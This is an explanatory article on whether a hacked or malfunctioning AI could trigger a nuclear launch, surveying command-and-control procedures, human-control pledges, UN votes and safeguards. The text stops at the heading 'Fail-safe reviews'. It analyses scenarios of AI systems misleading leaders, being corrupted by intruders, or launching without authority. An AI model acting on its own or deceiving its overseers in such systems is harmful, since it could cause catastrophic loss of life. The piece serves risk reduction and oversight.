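# Could a hacked or malfunctioning AI start a nuclear war?

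## How could an AI fault lead to a nuclear launch?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an unintended nuclear launch in three ways. An AI system that controls weapons could fire them itself. An AI system that analyses warnings or intelligence could malfunction and mislead the people who decide whether to launch. Or a hacker could corrupt either kind of system, or the data it receives, causing either result. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of what governments have published about their procedures, past false alarms, some experiments with AI models, and specialists' estimates based on these.

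All three possibilities concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. Most detailed public accounts describe the American system, much of which remains secret. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in that system, which grew piece by piece over decades without a single design. It has to meet what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. These two goals are in tension because a system that responds quickly and reliably to a real order leaves less opportunity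 to catch a mistaken one.

### From detection to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council policy. As the Congressional Research Service explains in a briefing for Congress, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The rest of the system informs the president and carries out the president's decision. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) divides this work into four functions: detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending an authenticated decision to the forces, and keeping control of the surviving forces.

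Satellites detect a launch first, using infrared sensors that pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send them to a command centre in the Pentagon, the joint US-Canadian warning command (NORAD) and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Ground radars can add a separate observation, but according to Knight-Boyle only about ten minutes after an intercontinental missile has left its silo.

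The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, describes how machines and people together assess a possible attack. Sensors report an event, and staff combine the reports with intelligence. Automated displays then show what the sensors have found, while officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. Finally, the commander of NORAD judges whether an attack on North America is in progress. The Pentagon looks for two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

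A warning of attack moves to a higher stage of review only as the evidence for it grows. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reconstructs the American stages from unclassified sources. An indication from one sensor system prompts a first conference among operators. If a second system corroborates it, a higher conference assesses the threat, and only a high-confidence assessment leads to a conference with the president. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that even the worst false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president. But in the decade or so before the paper was written, it says, presidents were told several times of an ambiguous threat, because more countries were testing more missiles.

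In that conference, the head of STRATCOM would brief the president on the options, most of which planners have prepared in advance. The president can choose one, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait. Senior advisers are supposed to join, but Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents some had failed to join the call, and that occasionally no advisers had joined, leaving the president alone with the head of STRATCOM.

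A president launches nuclear weapons by giving an order to a command centre, not by pressing a button. The briefcase known as the "football" holds the plans, and a card with a code on it serves only to prove the president's identity to the centre. The centre then turns the decision into a short coded message, which the launch crews must authenticate before they act. Public accounts differ on the defence secretary's role. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, the defence secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president; Blair insisted that the defence secretary confirms nothing. Such a check would only establish who gave the order, and the sources agree that the president needs no one's approval to launch.

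Nobody can recall a missile in flight. By Blair's figures, as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order, and submarines could begin firing after about fifteen. Bombers would need about eight hours to come within range.

### How much time leaders have

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to respond before the warheads land, detection, assessment, briefing, decision and launch must all fit into that time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that less than ten minutes would remain for the decision itself. Blair estimated that in some situations the president would get a 30-second briefing and then have six minutes or less to decide.

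Launch on warning means firing after an attack is detected but before it lands. Barrett and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for acting on one kind of sensor, satellite or radar, and use "launch under attack" for waiting for both. They assumed that the United States and Russia wait for both in calm periods and accept one in a crisis, though they acknowledged that outsiders do not know for certain when either country follows each practice. If they are right, leaders would require less evidence in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

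A president can launch on warning of an attack but doesn't have to. Defenders of the option, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, argue that a president can afford to wait because submarines would probably survive a first strike and bombers can take off early. They also think it unlikely that any president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Blair, who campaigned for the elimination of nuclear weapons, replied that the freedom to wait means little in practice. Officers follow checklists that lead towards a quick response and rehearse it in exercises, and the silo-based missiles are lost if they are still on the ground when the warheads arrive. Both sides may be right, since a president can be free to wait even if the procedure makes it easier to launch.

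Many paths to nuclear war would unfold more slowly. If a conventional war goes badly for one side or a regional crisis drags on, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, writes Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He describes the decision as the end of a long process that draws on many systems, many of them outside NC3. More time gives people more chances to catch an error, but it also lets a wrong assessment spread from one report to the next until nobody remembers that it came from a machine.

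### Kinds of unintended launch

Specialists distinguish three ways nuclear weapons could be used by mistake or without authority. An accidental launch is unintended and results from a technical failure. An unauthorised launch is deliberate, but nobody with legal authority ordered it. In an inadvertent nuclear war, leaders lawfully and deliberately order a launch because they wrongly believe their country is under attack or about to be.

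Authors use different terms. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses "misinformed" nuclear war for cases in which leaders act on false information or faulty analysis. This is close to inadvertent war but broader, since leaders could also misjudge a real event. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a framework from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, names four pathways: doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental. These differences make estimates harder to compare, because a figure for "accidental" nuclear war in one work may include false alarms that another counts separately.

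A second set of terms describes how much control a person has over a machine. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the system acts without anyone approving its actions or standing by to intervene. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* bases these distinctions on a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, which requires an operator to select and authorise the specific targets.

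People often mistake that definition for a rule. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which officials and foreign leaders often cite, does not require a human in the loop. The US government has separately promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, and other nuclear powers have promised human control in their own words. Different groups still mean different things by "autonomous weapons", as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026.

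Keeping a human in the loop for a nuclear launch means a person makes the final decision, but it doesn't determine what that person knows. Any inadvertent nuclear war would have a human in the loop, because a leader has to order the launch.

### Three routes from a fault to a launch

Most people have seen the version in which an AI launches nuclear weapons by itself. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer tries to fire American missiles on its own, and in *The Terminator* (1984), another computer starts a nuclear war. This story probably appeals to film-makers more than one about a wrong entry in an intelligence summary. Popular accounts already reduce the launch process to a single dramatic moment with a leader and a button, and a rogue machine keeps that moment while adding a villain.

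An AI could launch a nuclear weapon without a leader's order only if it had the power to fire, either because a government had given it that power or because it had got past the people and devices in its way. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) calls a machine that picks its own target and fires a "nightmare scenario", but regards fully autonomous lethal weapons as a fairly remote possibility. Knight-Boyle thinks any American launch without a president's order is extremely unlikely, given the locks, codes and multi-person procedures. Shanahan adds a political reason for confidence, which is that everyone understands the danger of automated launch and governments can ban it with one plain rule.

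No such rule is available against an AI that misinforms. Messmer worries more immediately about a warning system that reports an attack when there is none, and about recommendations that operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge. Many current AI systems find patterns in data in ways that even their makers struggle to explain, so an officer who doubts an alert may have no reasoning to examine. Shanahan worries mainly about AI in the intelligence and conventional military systems that surround NC3, where an error could shape a leader's view of a crisis without the leader knowing that AI was involved. Time pressure adds to the danger by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss problems that it does not flag.

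The safeguards against an unordered launch do little here, because the crews would receive a genuine order with matching codes, and the locks would open as designed. Knight-Boyle writes of the American system in general that technical measures guard strongly against launches without an order, while preventing a launch based on a misunderstanding depends on people. The usual example of such a person is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer's warning in 1983. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, doubts that Petrov's example is very reassuring, and cites a case of false intelligence in the US military that came to light in September 2026.

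An intruder could exploit the same weakness deliberately by altering a system's software, data or inputs. The compromised system might in principle be made to act, causing an unauthorised launch, or to mislead people, causing an inadvertent war. Misleading people would require less of the intruder, who would not have to control a weapon. An intruder could also wait for a crisis, whereas malfunctions happen at random. Knight-Boyle expects the exposure to grow because the older American equipment was largely protected from cyberattack by having no internet connection, and its replacements will not have that protection.

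These dangers also require less change from the present than an AI with its own launch authority. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes early-warning systems as already semi-automated, with AI now able to alter how they process, verify and present information. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, though he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems was almost certain. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. This explains why many specialists spend more effort on the problem of misled leaders than on rogue machines, though it doesn't prove that a misled leader is the more likely cause of a launch.

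### From a launch to a catastrophe

A nuclear launch, a large-scale nuclear war and an existential catastrophe are different events, though people who write about AI and nuclear weapons sometimes conflate them. A launch can involve a single weapon. The National Academies give a range of yields from a fraction of a kiloton to tens of megatons, where a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. A large-scale war would involve a substantial share of the American and Russian arsenals, and the US stockpile alone holds nearly 4,000 weapons. An existential catastrophe would kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

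Barrett and colleagues limit their gravest warning to large-scale nuclear war. They write that such a war could severely cut food production for years, which might lead to the collapse of civilisation and even to human extinction. Each of these steps is uncertain, and the warning does not support the idea that every nuclear explosion would threaten humanity's survival.

The overall risk is therefore a product:

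chance that an AI fault causes a launch × chance that the launch grows into a large-scale war × chance that such a war becomes an existential catastrophe

Each factor after the first is the probability of a step given that the previous step has happened. If each were one in ten, to take an illustrative figure, the probability of the whole chain would be one in a thousand. Evidence about software helps in estimating the first factor but is of almost no use for the third, which depends on smoke, climate and harvests.

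The way a fault leads to a launch can affect how large the launch is and whether the two governments have a chance to prevent another. A single missile fired through a technical failure would be a disaster, but the governments might still talk before either fired again. A leader who mistakenly believed that hundreds of warheads were on their way would be choosing how to respond to an all-out attack, so the first launch could be a large one.

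## Where is AI used in nuclear forces, and what have governments promised?

No nuclear-armed state has said publicly that it lets AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine have promised, in varying terms, that people will keep control. Governments have said far less about how AI might be used before that decision, such as to read warning data, analyse intelligence or draft plans. The United States has published the most, and its documents describe many experiments and plans but only a few uses that are certainly under way.

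Where AI is used depends partly on what counts as AI, because nuclear forces have relied on computers since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists early American examples: a network called SAGE that processed radar data for air defence, radars that filtered out clutter to find missiles, and satellites that by the 1970s could recognise a missile's heat automatically. Those machines followed rules that programmers had written. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reserves "AI" for systems that learn from large sets of data. The reasoning of these systems is hard to examine, unlike that of the older rule-based machines.

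### The United States

The best evidence that AI is already used somewhere in the American nuclear forces comes from the heads of STRATCOM. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to speed up human decisions. He described its adoption in the nuclear systems themselves as still to come. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, who told a House committee a year later that these tools were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. These statements don't make clear which data Correll meant, or whether any of it is used to judge a missile warning.

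There is firmer evidence that AI is used in intelligence analysis outside NC3. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which uses AI to detect objects in surveillance data and so speed up targeting. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites a December 2023 trial by the US, UK and Australia of algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Better submarine tracking could also help find those that carry nuclear missiles. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for mobile land-based missiles partly because AI might help an enemy locate American submarines.

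Public evidence of AI in early warning consists mostly of experiments. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has tested algorithms that identify missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and the US military is exploring whether AI can distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software that defends important networks against cyberattack without waiting for a human operator. Hays suggests similar tools could find and repair broken links in nuclear communications faster than people.

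The uses of AI in nuclear planning and maintenance are mainly proposals. Hays imagines software that would simulate an adversary's likely reactions in near real time during a crisis and identify options that advisers had missed. Kimball describes a more ambitious idea from some AI advocates, in which algorithms would draw up response options for the president after a confirmed attack. For maintenance, software could predict when an antenna or a hardened communications site will need repair. Hays puts this use in the lowest of his three risk categories, along with training simulators.

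Some uses that sound equally technical rank higher. Hays places AI that reroutes messages in the middle category, because it might accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation. The same category includes software that sorts information for command centres, since it changes what leaders see. His highest category includes automated threat assessments that drive a decision to launch on warning.

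As of January 2026, Hays writes, the United States had "not made an explicit policy decision" to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. He attributes this to both prudence and ambivalence. But AI could reach nuclear command without such a decision. The Pentagon is building a network called CJADC2 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, using AI to combine and analyse the data. The network is meant for conventional war, but Hays considers its main tools directly relevant to nuclear forces. Kimball says the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. If it does, a tool that officials approved for conventional operations could inform nuclear ones.

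### Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states

Su and colleagues report that in December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, discussed the force's use of AI with the Russian military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. He said the force was introducing AI to automate some routine operations, but that nobody had fully studied the technology even for those. He added that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His statement counts for more than outside speculation because he commands the force, although the word "currently" means he did not rule out such a change later. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for ordering retaliation that was built long before modern AI.

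Most of what outsiders believe about AI in China's nuclear forces is inference. China is thought to be fielding a layered warning network that includes satellites and several kinds of radar, and American officials say it may be moving towards launch on warning. Such a network would have to process a lot of data very quickly, so it is an obvious place to use AI, but Su and colleagues caution that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. They cite a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors for identifying targets, that photographed the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. This suggests that China may use AI to gather intelligence, but it is weak evidence about what Chinese commanders would see during a missile alert.

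When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3 in 2025, the British Ministry of Defence answered that research was under way to understand and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications. India has used AI in a conventional weapon near the nuclear threshold. During its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, it fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI, though this does not show that it has a programme to do so. There is even less public evidence about France, Israel and North Korea, and Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

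*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Today editorial also by Kimball, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into their nuclear command systems. That may well be right, but the public evidence is much better for the United States than for China or Russia, and secrecy can make a state look more cautious or more reckless than it is. The Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, campaigns for restrictions on these uses of AI.

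### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association keeps a list of official statements on human control, last reviewed in July 2026. The table lists the main ones by date. The Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation.

| Who, and when | Central wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", regardless of any use of AI | Control of the weapons |
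| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Execution and technical safeguards |
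| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of 2024 | support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| China, November 2025 white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| United States, report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution |
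| Russia, report to the same conference | human judgement has a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, without detail |

All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have now made some statement about AI in nuclear forces, as have India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. As recently as October 2025, Su and colleagues counted Russia, India, Israel and North Korea among the states without a clear official position. The Arms Control Association's list includes no promise from Israel or North Korea.

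A few other texts repeat or extend these promises. The Biden administration put the broad 2022 wording into its Nuclear Posture Review that October. France referred to the joint 2022 paper in its report to the 2026 conference. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint uses the same language about informing and executing decisions, so Pakistan has accepted a broader formula than the one in its own statement.

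### How much the wording covers

Suppose an AI system reads satellite data and reports a probable missile attack. An officer passes the report up, the president orders retaliation, and a crew fires. This would keep the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a human made the decision, even if everything the president knew about the attack came from the software.

The 2022 joint paper also covers earlier steps. Reading the satellite data is surely critical to informing the president, so the three governments would have to keep "human control and involvement" there too. It is unclear how much this would require. "Involvement" might mean an analyst who examines the raw data independently, or one who glances at a screen and agrees. In October 2025 Su and colleagues noted that no government had fully spelled out which actions count as "critical". Clearer wording would also not settle whether a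 human in the loop would catch the error.

Section 1638 mostly protects the last steps before a launch. As Hays quotes it, Congress said that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards by affecting how weapons function or how messages from commanders are checked, or by removing human action from carrying out the president's order. In the example, this covers the launch crew and the message it receives, but not the satellite data. The section is a statement of policy, phrased with "should not". In 2023, some members of Congress had proposed a firmer measure, a bill to forbid the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

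In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The American report of 2026 has similar language but omits "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association reads this as reaffirming the same policy, which is probably what the administration intended. Still, someone could read the new wording as requiring a person only somewhere in the process, rather than for each critical action.

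China's white paper is hard to compare with the others because its sentence on human control refers to "relevant weapons systems" and does not mention nuclear weapons or the information that leaders receive. China's clearest nuclear commitment is still the one Xi made with Biden. The Russian report covers the entire nuclear field and calls the human role an "immutable constant", but it describes what Russia says it already does and does not name any action that machines are forbidden to take.

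Governments also disagree about the basic terms. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control". Russia opposes using that phrase in international agreements because, it says, international law does not clearly define it. It rejects "explainability" for the same reason. For conventional weapons, the United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Some objections to the promise came from states without nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States drafted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other countries to join. The first version contained the broad sentence about human control over nuclear decisions, but the current version does not. Su and colleagues explain that officials from non-nuclear states worried in private meetings that the principle might lead governments to regard nuclear use as legitimate as long as a person had ordered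 it.

### The United Nations resolution

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved Mexico's proposed resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter that follows UN disarmament talks. On 1 December, the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

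The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of the entire nuclear command, control and communications system, beyond just the decision to launch, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they put those policies into practice. The resolution is not legally binding.

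None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani summarise the reasons that several of them gave:

- Russia called it premature for the Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. China reasoned in a similar way but abstained.
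- Pakistan thought that the text missed risks outside command systems. It also said that the drafters had overlooked how much nuclear states differ in running these systems and in what they disclose about them.

The Western objection has some basis. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament and its verification, while Hays and others argue that better analysis of warning data could give leaders more time to confer. But the sponsors had asked for human control of nuclear command systems that contain AI, not for a ban on AI in those systems. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control of the most critical actions. The resolution was broader, and it also asked states to publish their policies and explain how they work. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their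 behaviour. That seems more convincing than the idea that any of them opposed human control.

The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. The delegation was explaining its vote on this broader resolution, although people sometimes cite the warning as its reason for the nuclear vote.

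Talks since then have produced little. Under the broader resolution, states held informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, which Kimball calls inconclusive. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to carry out or enforce the human-control principle, and in September Arms Control Today reported that there were still no sustained discussions. Resolution 80/23 placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in autumn 2026.

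Separate UN talks, which cover autonomous weapons but not nuclear command, ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

### Why nobody can check

Even a perfectly worded promise would be hard to verify. Traditional arms control deals mainly with objects. Kimball notes that governments could check a freeze on the number of missile launchers remotely, using their own satellites and other means. Human control depends on software, procedures and training inside some of a state's most secret facilities. Even if an inspector got in, they might see a version of a program that engineers would replace the following week. A government that showed a rival its warning software would also reveal its own weaknesses.

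An inspector would have to know several things to judge whether a person truly controls a decision, including how much time that person gets, what else they can consult, and how often people in that job overrule the machine. A drill might provide some of this information, but people may behave differently in a real crisis.

Su and colleagues cite experts who consider the existing commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them. This criticism is fairer for promises that cover only the final decision, since no nuclear-armed government has shown any wish to hand that decision to a computer, and promising not to requires them to give up almost nothing. It is too harsh for promises that also cover the information behind the decision, which could influence what a military buys and how it trains its officers, even without foreign verification.

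Proposals for stronger commitments begin with measures that reveal less. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and their precautions. He would also keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from the equipment used to authorize a launch, a rule that would at least be easier to define than "involvement". Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which they believe no state yet operates. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling its system conventional.

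## What stands between a fault and a launch?

The strongest safeguards on American nuclear weapons protect against accidents and against people who have no authority to use them. At least two people must be present when anyone has access to a weapon, coded locks block a launch, and crews check that an order is genuine. None of this would stop a president who orders a launch because of a false warning. Preventing that depends on how people and sensors check a report of attack before it reaches the president. AI seems more likely to change these checks than the locks.

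### Accidental detonation

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook, sets limits on the chance that a weapon explodes by accident. In normal conditions, a weapon that has not received the signals to enable and arm it must have no more than a one in a billion chance of a nuclear detonation over its lifetime. If each of the nearly 4,000 American warheads exactly met that limit, the chance that any of them would ever detonate in normal conditions without those signals would be about one in 250,000. For an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. These are design requirements, and nobody could confirm them by counting accidents.

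Designers meet the limits partly by shielding the parts that set off the explosion from stray electricity. The shield opens only for distinctive signals. One represents human intent. A person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it, so a fault in the weapon's electronics should not be able to supply it. Another depends on the weapon sensing its intended flight path. Other components fail early in a fire or crash, which disables the weapon.

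The limits apply to detonation. A missile launched by a technical failure would be dangerous even if its warhead never exploded, because the other side would see it coming.

### Launches that nobody ordered

The two-person rule guards against an insider. At least two people must be present whenever someone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised action. The Pentagon requires a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview before it assigns anyone to this work, and it re-evaluates them periodically.

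Codes stop a crew from acting on its own. The crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a launch code from outside. On bombers, a circuit keeps the crew from using the nuclear bombs and cruise missiles until a code arrives. Crews receive these codes through the launch order, after the president authorises it. Some weapon systems also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right combination.

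Protection varies between weapons. Some let people disable the warhead without an explosion, and some damage their own critical parts if they sense tampering, but the Department of Defense states that neither feature is on every weapon. The United States finished adding coded devices to its missile submarines only in 1996 or 1997, according to *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

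Separation from public networks should keep outside intruders from reaching the system. Officials have published much less about this separation than about locks, and the handbook's chapter on surety does not discuss computer networks. Knight-Boyle expects newer equipment to lose this separation, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes plans that could cause this. Officials have discussed joining nuclear and conventional command systems, and the Pentagon wants to draw on commercial systems for future improvements. Neither plan requires a link to the public internet, but both would bring in equipment that many more people build, update and use. Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack.

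### The cost of a lock

Any lock could also block a legitimate launch if a code arrives garbled or a device sticks. This is the always/never requirement in practice. The Pentagon's handbook distinguishes reliability, which concerns what has to work, from safety, which concerns how things fail, and says designers have to trade safety features against performance. For example, a type of explosive that resists heat and shock makes an accident less likely, but some weapons do without it because it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind. A separate Department of Defense directive requires officials making a decision about safety, security or control to consider its effect on the other two.

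Military planners don't consider failing to launch a safer error than launching by mistake, because an enemy who expected no response might be more tempted to attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the State Department, counts a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk, alongside accidental, unauthorised and inadvertent escalation.

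A device that destroys a missile after launch could undo a mistake, but a military would worry that an enemy could learn to trigger it. An official American review covered this option for missiles in 1992 and later for bombs. Little is public about what the reviewers recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on their advice.

The same tension affects proposals to require a second person's consent to a launch. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the decision to a single leader. He takes seriously the arguments that a crisis may leave no time for a group to decide and that an enemy might hope to paralyse the system by killing someone whose consent it needs. But he thinks scholars have dismissed the alternatives too quickly. A second decision-maker would probably be more useful against a rash leader than against a false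 warning, because both people would see the same information.

### A valid order based on false information

If a faulty warning misled the president, the order would still be genuine and pass every check on who sent it. American military law requires launch crews to obey lawful orders and generally lets them assume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. An order to retaliate against an incoming attack would not look illegal to two officers underground, who cannot see the sensor data and so could not catch the error. The two-person rule doesn't help if both people have received the same false report. Wellerstein doubts that officers can be relied on to refuse even an obviously insane order, as some people hope. A misled president's order would not seem insane, because it would fit the situation everyone thought they were in.

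To prevent a launch based on a false warning, somebody has to find the error before the president gives the order.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical defence against a false warning is the requirement to check it with two kinds of sensor, which the Pentagon calls "dual phenomenology". US Strategic Command uses this method to judge the threat from a possible missile launch seen from space, according to the Nautilus Institute's essay *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*.

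Checking satellites against radars works only if the two fail independently. As an invented example, suppose the satellites give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the radars do the same for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose one program processes the data from both, and on one day in a thousand an error in it makes both appear to show an attack. Matching false alarms would then be a thousand times as frequent.

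AI could create this kind of shared weakness through data fusion, in which software combines measurements from many sensors into one verdict. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any single sensor, speeds up detection and keeps the system working if a sensor breaks. But Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, warn that it can also leave operators unable to trace the verdict back to a particular kind of sensor. Under time pressure, operators might rely on a confident combined verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree. Kimball quotes a similar warning by Shanahan that a picture assembled by AI "may create false confidence" in the information leaders receive. A military could keep some of fusion's benefits by using separate software for each type of sensor and showing officers both results.

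Two sensors can also agree because a rocket really has taken off. It might be a test or a space launch, and the error would be to mistake it for an attack. This is one reason people assess a warning before they alert the president. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context to tell whether one is a threat. An officer might doubt a warning on the grounds that no crisis is under way, or that nobody would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. Several false alarms during the Cold War tested this kind of judgement.

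AI might make that officer's work easier. Agahi suggests that it could spot readings that point to a broken sensor, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Such a filter would leave officers with fewer false alarms to check, but if it were too strict it might hide a real attack. The always/never problem therefore applies to software too, because designers have to choose how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid missing an attack.

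### China and other states

Other nuclear powers have released so little about their safeguards that it is hard to say which of them have locks comparable to the American ones.

Richter and Tom, who write for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, think that China probably does not require two kinds of sensor to agree before it retaliates. It has built the infrared satellites and large radars it would need for such a rule. But Chinese military writers stress a fast response, and they mostly propose technical ways to deal with false alarms, including AI. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical publications on AI, which found that Chinese researchers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing something real. They also report that a head of research for China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

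In 2021 an article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom consider it unlikely that China has done so, but acknowledge that nobody outside the country can be very confident about its rules. Their case rests largely on what Chinese authors do not discuss in open publications, which is weak evidence because China would probably keep such a rule secret.

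### Fail-safe reviews

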